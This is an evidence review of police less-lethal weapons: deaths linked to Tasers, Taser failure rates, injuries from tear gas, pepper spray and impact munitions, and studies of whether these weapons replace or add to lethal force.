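Journalists have compiled the largest counts of deaths because the US government has no reliable count. Dunklin and colleagues report that police involvement was recorded in federal mortality data for at most 34% of the deaths in the Associated Press's "Lethal Restraint" investigation.

Reuters (2017) searched court records, police reports and news stories and found 1,005 people in the United States who had died from 1983 to July 2017 after police used Tasers on them. Coroners or medical examiners cited the Taser as a cause or contributing factor in 153 (21%) of the 712 cases for which Reuters obtained official rulings on the cause of death. The manufacturer accepted responsibility for only 24 deaths, all from secondary injuries such as falls or burns. By the end of 2018, Reuters's count had reached 1,081, according to VOA's *US Communities Rethinking Taser Use After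 Deaths*.

Reuters's count includes deaths with other obvious possible causes, such as those of 17 people who choked on bags of drugs while officers shocked them. In most cases officers used other kinds of force as well as the Taser. The Taser was the only force alleged in 120 of the 442 wrongful-death lawsuits that Reuters found.

The Associated Press counted 1,036 deaths from 2012 to 2021 after police used force other than guns. Officers had used Tasers in 538 of these cases and had held someone face down in at least 740, which means that many cases involved both. Medical officials cited some kind of police force as a cause or contributing factor in about half of the 1,036 deaths, but this does not show how often they blamed a Taser. The Appeal, an American news site that covers criminal justice, later described all 538 as people "killed by Tasers or stun guns", which the Associated Press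 had not found.

Official rulings can also overstate or understate a Taser's role in a death. An examiner may list a Taser only because the person died soon after a shock. Other examiners have blamed "excited delirium", a supposed state of extreme agitation that major medical groups reject as a diagnosis, and not mentioned the force used. Dunklin and his co-reporters found hundreds of rulings that attributed deaths to accidents, drugs or existing illness instead of force, some based on discredited science.

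| Count | Period | Deaths | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1983 to July 2017 | 1,005 | Deaths after Taser use, with or without other force |
| Reuters, official rulings | 1983 to July 2017 | 153 | Deaths in which an examiner cited the Taser, among 712 rulings |
| Manufacturer, as reported by Reuters | Up to 2017 | 24 | Deaths from falls, fires and other secondary injuries |
| Seewer and colleagues | 2012 to 2021 | 538 | Deaths after police force that included a Taser but not a gun |

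The counts overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. They broadly agree, at about 50 deaths a year after Taser use in recent years.

Calculating the risk also requires the number of uses, which is even less certain. Using Kroll's estimate of 250,000 a year, the Associated Press's count gives about one death after every 4,600 uses. But Gilbert and his colleagues wrote that police shoot "tens of thousands" of Americans with Tasers each year. If the real number is 50,000, the rate is about 1 in 900. Different definitions of a use may explain some of the gap, since one person can receive several shocks and some police forces record a use when an officer only draws the weapon.

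If Tasers contributed to 21% of these deaths, as in the rulings that Reuters collected, the risk of a Taser contributing to a death would be between about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 22,000. This estimate is rough because the Associated Press's reporters believe they missed some deaths, and the true share could be well above or below 21%.

The risk also varies widely between people. More than half of the 1,028 deaths Reuters had counted by early 2018 involved people in groups that Axon itself considers at higher risk, according to Euronews' *Over half US Taser deaths were vulnerable individuals says report* (2018). These groups include small children, pregnant women, the elderly, and people with heart problems or drugs in their system. The risk is probably much lower than average for a fit 25-year-old who receives one five-second shock on soft ground, and much higher for a man with heart disease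 who has taken cocaine and whom officers shock five times and then pin face down.

### How often Tasers fail

Axon's executives and marketing materials have claimed that Tasers work 80% to 97% of the time in the field. Gilbert and colleagues obtained data on more than 30,000 uses by 12 big-city police departments and found lower rates in all of them. El Paso had the highest, at 79.5%, and Indianapolis the lowest, at 54.7%. Seven of the 12 were below 70%.

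The departments' figures are not directly comparable. If an officer fires three times and only the third shock works, Los Angeles counts one success in three, while New York counts one officer who succeeded. That helps explain why Los Angeles reported a 57% success rate and New York 77%. Axon objected that such data can leave out people who surrender at the sight of a Taser. This is a reasonable point about the weapon's overall value, but those surrenders don't make a Taser more likely to stop a suspect once an officer fires it.

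A Taser can fail if a probe misses, catches in a thick coat or falls out. Close range is a particular problem because the probes need room to spread. The X2 model fires them only seven degrees apart, so they need about nine feet to reach the recommended 12-inch gap. Yet in New York and Fort Worth, officers fired about three-quarters of their shots from seven feet or less. The Taser 7, which Axon released in 2018, has a wider angle designed to work from four feet.

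Making the weapon safer for the heart may have made it less effective. In New York, Los Angeles and Houston, officers rated the newer, lower-powered models 6 to 7 percentage points less effective than the older ones. The difference remained after the reporters adjusted for factors such as the type of offence. Axon says its tests found the models equally effective, but the only publicly available study involved four people. The narrower angle between the X2's probes may explain part of the decline, but it can't explain the results for the X26P, which kept the X26's angle.

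A failed shock can make an encounter more dangerous. In 2016, police in Burlington, Vermont, tried to subdue Phil Grenon, a mentally ill 76-year-old who was standing silently in his shower with two knives. Pepper balls had barely affected him. An officer fired an X2 Taser from three or four feet away, much too close for the probes to spread properly. Grenon screamed, brushed the probes away and came out swinging the knives. A second officer's Taser also failed, and a third officer shot and killed him.

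Gilbert and his colleagues found 258 cases from 2015 to 2017 in which police shot and killed someone after a Taser failed to stop them. In 106 of these, the person became more violent after the shock. Some of the 258 people would probably have been shot anyway. Almost none of them appear in the counts of deaths after Taser use, because Reuters excluded nearly everyone whom police also shot and the Associated Press left out deaths involving officers' guns.

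When a Taser fails, officers can also fire again, which may take them past the 15-second limit. The National Institute of Justice advised officers to consider other options if a prolonged shock does not work, because more electricity may not subdue someone who is severely intoxicated or mentally ill. To follow that advice, an officer has to tell within seconds whether the person is resisting, convulsing or unable to understand the order.

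## What harm do tear gas, pepper spray and impact munitions cause?

Tear gas and pepper spray usually cause pain that fades within an hour. They are more dangerous to people who can't get away, and a tear-gas canister can kill someone it hits in the head. Impact munitions have a worse record of lasting injury, especially to the eyes. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often either kind of weapon seriously hurts people, because most studies count patients rather than everyone police sprayed, gassed or shot at.

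### How irritants work

CS and OC act on nerve endings that detect harm. CS activates a receptor that also responds to mustard and garlic, and it is about 10,000 times as potent as those natural triggers (*Chemical Irritants*, 2023, by Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups; a chapter of Physicians for Human Rights' report on crowd-control weapons, *Lethal in Disguise 2*). OC activates a different receptor, the one that makes chilli peppers feel hot. Either chemical makes the eyes water and clamp shut, tightens the airways and causes coughing. These are protective reflexes, so they can be intense even if the chemical has done no damage. The effects of CS typically last 10 to 30 minutes, and those of OC 30 to 60.

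The tear gas CS is a powder at room temperature, and a canister uses heat to disperse it into the air as fine particles. The harm it does depends on its concentration in the air and on how long someone breathes it. Toxicologists often multiply the two to calculate a dose, so ten minutes at 100 milligrams per cubic metre gives a dose of 1,000 milligram-minutes per cubic metre.

By this measure, CS has a very wide safety margin. The dose that incapacitates half the people exposed is between 4 and 20, while the estimated dose that kills half is between 25,000 and 100,000. At the centre of an outdoor cloud from a single grenade, the concentration can reach 2,000 to 5,000 milligrams per cubic metre. Someone standing there would take in an incapacitating dose within a second. Reaching the bottom of the lethal range would take at least five minutes at that concentration, but most people run and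 the wind disperses the cloud.

The margin is much narrower for people who can't leave. Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO cite American emergency guidelines under which CS can be lethal at 140 milligrams per cubic metre for ten minutes, or at 11 for an hour. Such guidelines are deliberately cautious and allow for vulnerable people, which helps explain why their limits are so far below the dose that kills half of those exposed. Multiplying concentration by time also seems to understate the danger of long exposure, since the one-hour limit is equivalent to 660 milligram-minutes per cubic metre, less than half the ten-minute figure of 1,400.

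Suppose a canister releases 10 grams of CS in a closed room measuring five metres by four, with a 2.5-metre ceiling. Once the CS has spread evenly through the room's 50 cubic metres of air, its concentration is 200 milligrams per cubic metre, which is above the ten-minute limit. A second canister doubles the concentration to 400. In a windy square, the same two canisters might only make people's eyes stream.

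An officer who fires one tear gas canister doesn't control the dose people receive, because it also depends on how many canisters other officers fire, which way the wind blows and whether the crowd has a way out. In Portland, Oregon, police used chemical munitions more than 20 times on some nights in 2020, according to *Health issues and healthcare utilization among adults*, a survey of people exposed to tear gas there. During protests in Colombia in 2021, police used launchers that can release dozens of grenades at once. The dose is also hard to check afterwards, because there is no known blood or tissue test for these chemicals and police rarely measure how much is in the air.

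*Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects* (Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou, 2015) reviewed 35 studies and found that life-threatening and long-term effects of CS, a tear gas, were associated with enclosed spaces. In one study of CS exposure in a Hong Kong detention centre, all 184 people had injuries, and the researchers suspected that the injuries were worse because the people were crowded together and couldn't escape. CS can also be dangerous to healthy people outdoors. After an American military exercise with CS on a humid day, followed by hard physical training, several trainees needed intensive care.

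Children face a higher risk because they are smaller and breathe faster. The published studies include a three-month-old baby who was presumably gassed unintentionally.

Officers typically use hand-held pepper spray from 0.3 to 3 metres away. A direct jet to the face can injure the surface of the eye. The percentage printed on the can is a poor guide to the spray's strength because it doesn't show how hot the pepper extract is. Researchers have not established a lethal dose for the extract, oleoresin capsicum (OC).

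### What irritants have done to people

*Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) is the main review of injuries. It combined 31 studies from 11 countries, published between 1990 and early 2015, which covered protests, arrests, training exercises and accidents. The studies described 5,131 injured people, of whom two died and 58 had permanent disabilities. (One passage gives 67 disabilities, but the itemised total is 58.) These people had 9,261 injuries, of which about 74% were minor, 17% were moderate and 9% were severe enough to need professional medical care.

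One of the two deaths was in Bahrain, where a man stopped breathing after someone fired CS into his home. The other was in Nepal, where a tear-gas projectile contributed to a fatal head injury. Neither death involved pepper spray.

The review left out people who died in stampedes set off by irritants, the danger Heyns warned about in his report to the United Nations. Haar and colleagues mention four such stampedes, in Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Zimbabwe and South Africa, which killed at least 89 people in total. Panic in a crowd may therefore kill many more people than the chemical does. A regulator would miss this risk by asking only whether CS is toxic, or by testing it only on volunteers in an open field.

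The canister is dangerous too. Police launchers can fire canisters a long way, and some officers fire them straight at people. In the 2017 review, these projectiles caused 231 injuries. Of these, 27% were severe, compared with 7% of injuries from sprays and 12% of those from airborne irritant. At least four people lost the sight in an eye, at least three lost a limb, and one was left in a persistent vegetative state.

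Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO updated the review with 41 studies published between 2015 and early 2022. They found 14 deaths, 11 in Iraq and three in Syria, all after canisters hit people in the head. The canisters used in Iraq were probably unusually deadly. The two groups report that a typical American CS canister weighs 25 to 50 grams, while the military-grade ones fired at Iraqi protesters weighed 250 to 280 grams. At the same speed, the heavier canisters carry at least five times as much energy.

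Deaths from canister impacts were easier to prevent than deaths from gas in a closed room, since they didn't depend on wind or ventilation. Police can fire canisters away from people or choose lighter ones. Dropping canisters from a drone doesn't remove the risk, because a falling canister is likely to hit the head or shoulders of anyone below it. A law that treats tear gas purely as a chemical would not address the impacts that caused most of the deaths in these two reviews.

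It is hard to say whether CS or OC is more harmful. In the 2017 review, 28% of CS injuries were severe, compared with 6% of OC injuries. In the update, the figures were 10% for CS and 12% for OC. This reversal mostly reflects differences in the studies reviewed, not changes in the chemicals. Neither review found a death from OC, but three people in the update permanently lost vision, two after a pepper ball hit the eye and one after a direct spray.

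### Symptoms that last

Of the 58 people with permanent disabilities in the 2017 review, 23 had asthma or other lasting breathing problems, 14 had psychiatric symptoms, three had chronic skin conditions and 18 had been hit by projectiles. All 23 breathing cases seem to come from a single Turkish study of 93 people exposed at protests. Doctors have documented lasting respiratory illness after tear gas, but 23 out of 93 is not a reliable estimate of how common it is, because people with a persistent cough are more likely to join a study about it.

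There is less evidence about reproductive health. In the Portland survey, 36% of respondents who could menstruate reported worse cramps after exposure and 24% reported heavier bleeding, according to Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO. The online survey was voluntary, and people with symptoms had more reason to answer it. Stress, lost sleep and weeks of nightly protests could also disrupt menstruation.

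*More than tears*, a later American study of reproductive outcomes, notes that people in the Portland data who reported more exposure to tear gas also reported more menstrual irregularities. This dose-response relationship is harder to attribute to who chose to answer, and it is what one would expect if tear gas were the cause. But people with more exposure had probably also attended more protests, so stress and exhaustion might produce the same pattern. The study also cites limited evidence of increased miscarriage in Bahrain, Palestine and Chile, where violence and the lack of any controlled comparison make the cause hard to establish.

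Psychological effects may be more common than physical disability. Of 2,257 adults in Portland who reported exposure to tear gas, 72% said they were more fearful, tired, anxious or easily startled. After the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey, doctors gave psychiatric evaluations to 117 people who had sought care or an injury assessment, and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 23%. Many of these people had also seen or suffered other police violence, so the gas can't explain all of the psychological harm.

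The "reversible effects" test in the two American drone bills is therefore hard to apply to CS. Its effects are usually reversible, but nobody has followed enough people for long enough to know how often they are permanent.

### How impact munitions injure

An impact munition's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so doubling its speed quadruples the energy. In 1977, a US Army laboratory concluded that severe damage was very likely above about 120 joules, and many later guidelines for less-lethal projectiles have relied on this figure.

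But the Army had tested rubber balls about an inch wide, and its threshold does not suit other shapes. Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO's *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022) explains that whether a projectile penetrates the body depends largely on how much energy it delivers to each square millimetre. The table compares a pellet of birdshot, a hunting ammunition that some police forces fire at crowds, with two wider projectiles at the Army's threshold.

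| Projectile | Energy | Width | Energy per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One birdshot pellet, at the muzzle | 8.4 joules | 3 mm | 1.2 joules |
| Rubber ball | 120 joules | 25 mm | 0.24 joules |
| Sponge-tipped round | 120 joules | 40 mm | 0.10 joules |

The pellet carries only 7% of the sponge round's energy but delivers about 12 times as much energy per unit area. It can pierce skin or an eye even though its total energy is far below the supposed danger level. This is why many impact munitions are wide, blunt or designed to flatten. A wide round can still fracture a skull or rupture an organ without breaking the skin, so a limit on energy per area would not be enough by itself either.

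An impact projectile slows as it travels, so it hits hardest at close range. Manufacturers therefore set minimum distances, such as 10 to 15 metres for some sponge rounds. But the further a projectile travels, the further it can stray from where the officer aimed. An error of one degree moves the point of impact by about 17 centimetres at 10 metres, 52 centimetres at 30 metres and 87 centimetres at 50 metres. A shot aimed at the top of the thigh could hit the ribs at 30 metres or the throat at 50. The target may also duck, or someone else may step in front.

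In tests, newer rounds can be accurate enough to hit only the lower third of the body at their intended distances. Officers in a riot are less accurate, partly because stress affects their aim and distance is hard to judge in a moving crowd. They may also have learned conflicting rules. Some guidelines call for aiming at the torso between the collarbones and the hips, while others call for avoiding the upper torso and aiming at the lower legs. A police department may use several weapons with different instructions at the same protest.

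Officers have sometimes fired these rounds at the ground so that they skip into people's legs. The bounce takes some energy out of the round and is meant to keep it low. But the angle of the bounce depends on the surface, and a round that hits a kerb or loose stone can fly up at someone's face. Older projectiles were especially inaccurate when fired this way.

Some cartridges release many projectiles at once, which spread out in a cone. At close range, several may hit the same person. At long range, an officer can't choose which part of the body the projectiles hit, or even which person. Better aim would not help much, because the ammunition itself causes the spread.

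### Deaths and blindness from impact munitions

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, a 2017 companion review by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, covered 26 studies and 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities. Hits to the head and neck accounted for about half the deaths and 83% of the disabilities.

Eye injuries from impact munitions are much more likely to be permanent than injuries to the arms or legs. Haar and colleagues found that seven of 738 arm and leg injuries (about 1%) caused permanent disability, while 261 of 310 eye injuries (84%) caused blindness in that eye. Roughly half of the eye injuries came from one study of surgical patients, all of whom had permanent damage, but without that study the share causing blindness is still 69%. Muscle can absorb a blow and heal, whereas the eye is soft. The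 bone around the eye can block part of a wide projectile, but a small one can fit through the opening of the socket.

The material also matters. Bullets containing metal accounted for 237 of the 300 disabilities. Many of these bullets were the rubber-coated type that Israeli forces have used, with a heavy metal core under about two millimetres of rubber. People often use the term "rubber bullets" for these as well as for sponge rounds and plastic batons, so the term is a poor guide to how dangerous a projectile is.

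The best-known deaths from rubber and plastic bullets were in Northern Ireland, where by the usual count British soldiers and police killed 17 people with them during the Troubles, including eight children. The review includes five groups of patients from Northern Ireland. In one group, four of 80 people injured by plastic bullets died. In another, doctors treated 155 people during a single week of disorder, and none died, although two were permanently disabled. So the same general type of weapon can seem quite deadly or fairly safe, depending on which patients a doctor writes about.

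During mass protests in Chile that began in October 2019, police fired impact munitions from cartridges that each held 12 balls, eight millimetres wide. Rodríguez, Peña and colleagues (2020), in *Ocular trauma by kinetic impact projectiles during civil unrest in Chile*, examined the records of the main eye-trauma hospital in Santiago for the six weeks to the end of November. Doctors there treated 182 people whose eye injuries they attributed to these projectiles. At the first examination, 33 could not perceive light with the injured eye, and surgeons had to remove the contents of 13 eyes. The patients' median age was 26, and 15 were under 18.

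Police rules required officers to fire from at least 30 metres, but that distance was based on a softer projectile than the one they were firing. An analysis found that the balls were only 20% rubber and that the rest included silica, barium sulphate and lead. They were harder than the police had said, so they could probably rupture an eye even from 30 metres.

The injuries continued despite daily reports from doctors starting on October 22, limits ordered by the police chief on November 10, and a ban on November 19. The hospital recorded nine more cases after the ban. Its figures are incomplete because it mainly serves patients with public insurance. *Psychological Experiences of Ocular Trauma and Traumatic Dental Injury Victims*, a later Chilean study, cites 460 severe eye injuries nationwide between October and December.

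The update to the impact-munition review found 2,190 injured people in studies from 2016 to 2021, of whom 12 died and 945 had permanent disabilities. The share with permanent disabilities rose from 15% in the earlier review to 43%. Most of the increase comes from birdshot fired by police in Indian-controlled Kashmir, so it doesn't show that these weapons in general became much more dangerous. The birdshot accounted for 1,669 of the injured people and 1,323 of the 1,575 eye injuries. The first report by Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO had not included this kind of metal pellet gun.

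Birdshot is ordinary hunting ammunition. Police in Kashmir call it less lethal when they fire it from more than 50 metres away, but it can still pierce an eye at that distance, and one count attributes at least 24 deaths in Kashmir since 2010 to pellet guns. Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO argue that police should treat birdshot as lethal and never use it on crowds. They are right that the "less lethal" label is misleading. If a law exempts less-lethal weapons and lets police decide which ammunition counts, an autonomous launcher loaded with birdshot might qualify for the exemption.

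Researchers still don't know the minimum impact energy that can blind someone. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a 2024 review, calls for eye doctors to work with ballistics and forensic specialists to find it. Without that threshold, a manufacturer can't show that a small projectile is safe for eyes at any useful speed.

### American protests since 2020

The protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 gave American doctors new evidence, though little of it comes from hospitals. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients who came to one trauma centre with injuries from impact munitions within 48 hours. That is a lot for one emergency department, but it is not known how many rounds police fired nearby, or how many injured people went elsewhere or stayed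 at home.

Researchers also searched for injuries outside hospital records. *After Floyd's killing, kinetic impact projectiles at protests*, a 2020 press release from the University of California, Berkeley, reported more than 100 head injuries. Such a search can find people who never saw a doctor, but it is more likely to find a fractured face than a bruised thigh, so it can't show what share of all hits were to the head. Still, the number of head injuries shows that rules about where to aim often failed, either because officers ignored the rules or because their shots missed.

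More recently, courts have examined how federal agents used these weapons during immigration operations. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, restricted agents' use of tear gas, pepper balls and similar weapons against protesters and journalists, and said she did not find the government's account of events credible. An appeals court considered her order too broad and suspended it later that month. The case concerned whether the force was lawful rather than how often it injured people, but it illustrates that people may not use these weapons as carefully as testers and manufacturers assume.

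### Why these percentages are not risks

In the 2017 reviews, 9% of injuries from irritants were severe, compared with 71% of survivors' injuries from impact munitions. Neither figure is the chance that a person will be severely injured when police use the weapon. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many people were exposed, and they seldom do.

Studies of hospital patients can greatly overstate each person's risk of severe injury and still miss most of the severe injuries. Suppose police gas a crowd of 10,000, and 200 people go to hospital, 18 of them with severe injuries. A study of the patients would report that 9% were severely injured, but the figure for the whole crowd would be 0.18%. If another 30 people with severe injuries stayed away from the hospital because they feared arrest, the true figure would be 0.48%, and the study would still report 9%.

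The reviews also combine very different groups of people, so a single study can dominate the results.

| Review | People | Deaths | Permanent disabilities | What dominates the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haar and colleagues, irritants | 5,131 injured | 2 | 58 | 3,671 people came from one American poison-control study of pepper spray |
| Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, irritants | 119,113 exposed | 14 | 19 | 104,940 people came from three studies of large databases |
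| Haar and colleagues, impact munitions | 1,984 injured | 53 | 300 | One study of fatal cases supplied 17 deaths, and one of eye surgery supplied 154 disabilities |
| Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, impact munitions | 2,190 injured | 12 | 945 | 1,669 people were victims of birdshot in Kashmir |

The 53 deaths among 1,984 people in the third row work out to 2.7%, but that percentage is misleading because 17 of the deaths come from an Israeli study that included only people who had died. Without that study, the figure falls to 1.8%. In the largest study, from a small hospital in Gaza, only one of 612 patients died. None of these figures measures the risk of dying if shot with a rubber bullet. Haar and colleagues state that they could not estimate the risk of injury in an exposed population.

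Publicity can leave out such caveats. Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO's *As Tear Gas Injures More Than 119,000 People* (2023), the press release for the updated report, says that irritants injured all these people "during protests". The underlying chapter describes them as people exposed to irritants, and its studies also cover arrests, training and accidents. More than half of the recorded injuries were brief symptoms, such as tears and pain, which irritants are meant to cause. Rohini Haar led both 2017 reviews and was lead author of the updated report, so the three are not independent. She told the Associated Press that the data did not allow an estimate of total deaths, according to *Report counts injuries in thousands from crowd dispersing devices*, a summary by the NCJA, an American criminal justice association.

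A few smaller studies come closer to measuring risk. Two of those in the 2017 irritants review followed people whom police had sprayed during arrests. In the Netherlands, 78 of 465 people exposed to pepper spray had injuries (17%). In London, where police used CS and a pepper-type spray, 93 of 99 did (94%). The gap is so wide that the researchers were probably counting different things as injuries. Neither study recorded a death or a permanent disability. By the rule of three, which also applies to the Taser figures, 465 exposures without a death rule out a risk of death above about 1 in 155. That is weak reassurance, and it applies only to hand-held spray used on one person at a time, not to canisters fired into a crowd.

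A legislator who wanted to exempt weapons below a certain risk of death could roughly estimate that risk for Tasers, but would struggle to do so for tear gas or impact munitions. Police would first need to record every canister and round they fired, with the type, the distance and whether people were indoors, and then match those records with hospital data. Even then, the result would be a range of risks. A single average would be misleading, because "impact munitions" include both a sponge round that hits a thigh from 20 metres and a cartridge of hard pellets fired at head height.

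## Does less-lethal force replace lethal force or add to it?

Police use Tasers and pepper spray in place of some fist fights and baton blows, but there is evidence that they use more force overall when they carry these weapons. No one yet knows whether the weapons reduce police shootings. The largest field study found no clear effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out a large one. Because gunshots are much deadlier than Tasers, the weapons could save lives overall even if they rarely replaced a shooting.

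People who argue for exempting less-lethal force often assume that it replaces lethal force. If a Taser shock takes the place of a bullet, a rule that delays the Taser could lead to a death. But the shock may instead replace talking, waiting or a hand on the arm, in which case police hurt people they would otherwise have left unharmed. Usage creep is the spread of a weapon from the emergencies that justified it to more routine situations like these.

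Police rules can allow less-lethal force both to replace lethal force and to add to it. Chicago's rules, according to *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018), let officers use a Taser on an "active resister", which included people who were only running away. Officers could use a gun only on an assailant likely to cause death or serious injury. So the rules allowed Tasers in many situations where officers were not allowed to shoot.

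### Fists, batons and injuries

The best-known evidence for replacement is about injuries rather than shootings. In *The effect of less-lethal weapons on injuries in police use-of-force events* (2009), John MacDonald, Robert Kaminski and Michael Smith analysed about 24,000 incidents from 12 American police departments and found that suspects were less likely to be hurt when officers used a Taser or pepper spray. A National Institute of Justice summary of closely related work reports reductions of 70% for Tasers and 65% for pepper spray.

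The results for officers are less consistent. The 2009 article reported lower odds of injury for them too, but according to the summary, Tasers did not change officers' odds of injury and pepper spray raised them by about 21%.

MacDonald and his co-authors also compared monthly injury rates in Orlando and Austin before and after police there adopted Tasers, and found that the rates fell by 25% to 62%. This comparison avoids one weakness of the main analysis, which is that officers choose when to fire. An officer may use a Taser early, before a struggle turns violent, so a lack of injuries may be due to the easier encounter rather than the weapon. But other changes in the two cities over the same period may have affected injury rates.

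*Police Use of Force, Tasers and Other Less-Lethal Weapons* (Alpert, Smith and colleagues, 2011) reports that many of the departments' records also did not show how serious the injuries were, so a bruise and a fractured skull could count equally. Whether probe punctures count as injuries matters even more. In a study that Ba and Grogger cite, Tasers injured 81% of suspects with punctures included and 32% without. Before-and-after comparisons also disagree widely. In the studies that Nielsen and colleagues reviewed, suspects' risk of injury after agencies adopted Tasers ranged from about a fifth of the earlier risk to more than six times that risk.

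Even if each incident becomes safer, the total number of injuries can rise if force is used more often. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007, the year after. The risk of injury in each incident would have had to fall by 43% to keep the number of injured people the same. Ba and Grogger, who cite these figures, warn that the increase could have had other causes, such as more crime.

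### Shootings in Chicago

Most incidents in these studies would never have involved a gun, so they can't show whether Tasers prevent shootings. The clearest evidence that they might comes from a training exercise that Sousa, Ready and Ault reported in 2010. They randomly assigned 32 officers to carry a Taser with their usual weapons and 32 to carry only their usual weapons. Faced with potentially lethal resistance, 17 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with seven with them. But nobody's life was at risk, and an officer may be more willing to rely on a Taser when failure has no consequences.

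Ba and Grogger studied police use of force in Chicago, where the department issued roughly 400 Tasers to patrol officers in March 2010. Until then, only sergeants and field training officers had carried them. They compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among these senior officers (all called "sergeants" below), who had Tasers throughout. If crime and reporting rules affected both groups equally, subtracting one change from the other would isolate the effect of the new Tasers.

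| Incidents per 100 officers a month | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, gun | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Sergeants, gun | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

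In the first two and a half years, patrol officers' total use of force rose by 0.53 incidents per 100 officers a month and sergeants' by 0.25. The difference of 0.28 is just over 10% of patrol officers' earlier rate, though it was only marginally significant. Patrol officers used Tasers much more and other force only slightly less, as the addition hypothesis predicts.

The result reversed after the department bought a new model of Taser and retrained its officers in late 2012. Ba and Grogger estimate that having Tasers then reduced patrol officers' total use of force by about 14%. But patrol officers used force about as often as they had before they got Tasers. The estimated reduction comes almost entirely from a rise in the use of force by sergeants, the comparison group. It is real only if patrol officers' use of force would have risen in the same way without Tasers. The two groups' use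 of force had followed parallel trends before 2010, but sergeants do a different job, so the assumption is open to doubt.

Police benefited more clearly than suspects did. The share of incidents in which an officer was hurt fell in both periods, while suspects' injuries did not change significantly. The data did not include the severity of injuries or any suspects who were minors.

Ba and Grogger found no significant evidence that Tasers reduced the use of guns, either in their 2018 study or in a later analysis, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). The 2018 study included 733 incidents involving firearms, far more than earlier studies but still too few for a precise answer. For the period after retraining, its best estimate is that Tasers reduced gun use by about a third, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a fall of more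 than three-quarters to a rise of about a fifth. These results don't establish whether Tasers prevented shootings in Chicago.

### Taser shifts in London

A randomised trial in London provides stronger evidence that carrying a Taser can increase other kinds of force. In *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues report on the City of London Police, the small force that covers the capital's financial district. Between June 2016 and June 2017, they randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 frontline shifts and compared them with 400 shifts without one.

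Officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without Tasers. Colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts as the Taser carriers used force 19% more often. Officers drew Tasers only nine times and fired them at people twice, according to the University of Cambridge, where the lead researcher, Barak Ariel, worked. Nearly all the additional force therefore took other forms, such as handcuffing or restraint. Suspects' injuries and complaints did not increase.

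Ariel's explanation is a "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes some people more aggressive and officers respond with more force. The researchers cite six assaults on officers during Taser shifts and three during the others. This is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time even if the Taser made no difference. Other explanations are possible too, because everyone knew who had a Taser. Officers who carried one might have been more willing to step into a confrontation, or their colleagues might have called on them for harder jobs.

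The Police Federation, which represents officers, objected that the force was small and unusual. PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* quotes it as saying that the force had fewer than 700 officers and recorded fewer than 6,000 incidents during the year. This is a good reason not to apply the 48% figure to Chicago or a rural county, but it doesn't undermine the comparison within London. The trial included only two Taser firings, which are too few to show whether Tasers replace guns.

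### Official figures on usage creep

The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) shows that reports of Taser use doubled from about 17,000 in the year to March 2018 to about 34,500 in the year to March 2021. They have been stable since, with 33,421 in the year to March 2025. Most of these reports don't involve a shock, because the Home Office also counts drawing a Taser, aiming it or putting its red dot on someone. In the latest year, 2,557 reports involved a discharge, or 8% of those that specified the type of use.

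The doubling overstates any increase in how readily officers used Tasers, because more officers had training and access to the weapon and police forces were getting better at recording its use. Officers have since fired Tasers less often. According to *The use of TASER devices in UK policing*, they fired probes nearly 3,250 times in the year to March 2021 and 2,515 times in the year to March 2025. These figures don't show usage creep in the sense of ever more people being shocked.

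Police appear to use Tasers well beyond situations in which they would otherwise shoot. Officers in England and Wales reported firing conventional guns only four times in the latest year. Even if Tasers had prevented ten times that many shootings, those cases would account for fewer than 2% of Taser discharges. Officers recorded the person's possession of a weapon as a factor in 65% of reports involving a Taser or an impact munition, but not in the other 35%. To detect usage creep, the Home Office would have to track whether that 35% share is growing.

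Figures published in 2026 also show no simple pattern. In Northern Ireland, reported uses of force rose by 20% to 22,827 in the year to March 2026, but police used Tasers and impact munitions less, according to the police service's *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland* (2026). In Los Angeles, police shootings rose from 29 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, according to *LAPD Report Shows Sharp Increase in Officer Shootings* (2026). Less serious uses of force rose by 10%, from 1,448 to 1,595, and about 284 of the 2025 cases involved less-lethal launchers or beanbag shotguns.

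The Los Angeles figures don't disprove the idea that less-lethal force replaces lethal force. More dangerous encounters could increase both kinds of force, and there might have been more than 47 shootings without less-lethal weapons. Protests also affected the total number of uses of force. In June 2025, when people demonstrated against federal immigration operations, police recorded 137 more uses of force than in the previous June.

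### How many extra uses would cancel out one prevented shooting?

Suppose, for illustration, that a police shooting kills with probability 0.3 and a less-lethal use kills with probability 0.001. Replacing one shooting with one less-lethal use prevents 0.3 − 0.001 = 0.299 expected deaths. Each additional use, where police would otherwise have used no force, adds 0.001. One replaced shooting therefore offsets the expected deaths from 0.299 ÷ 0.001 = 299 additional uses.

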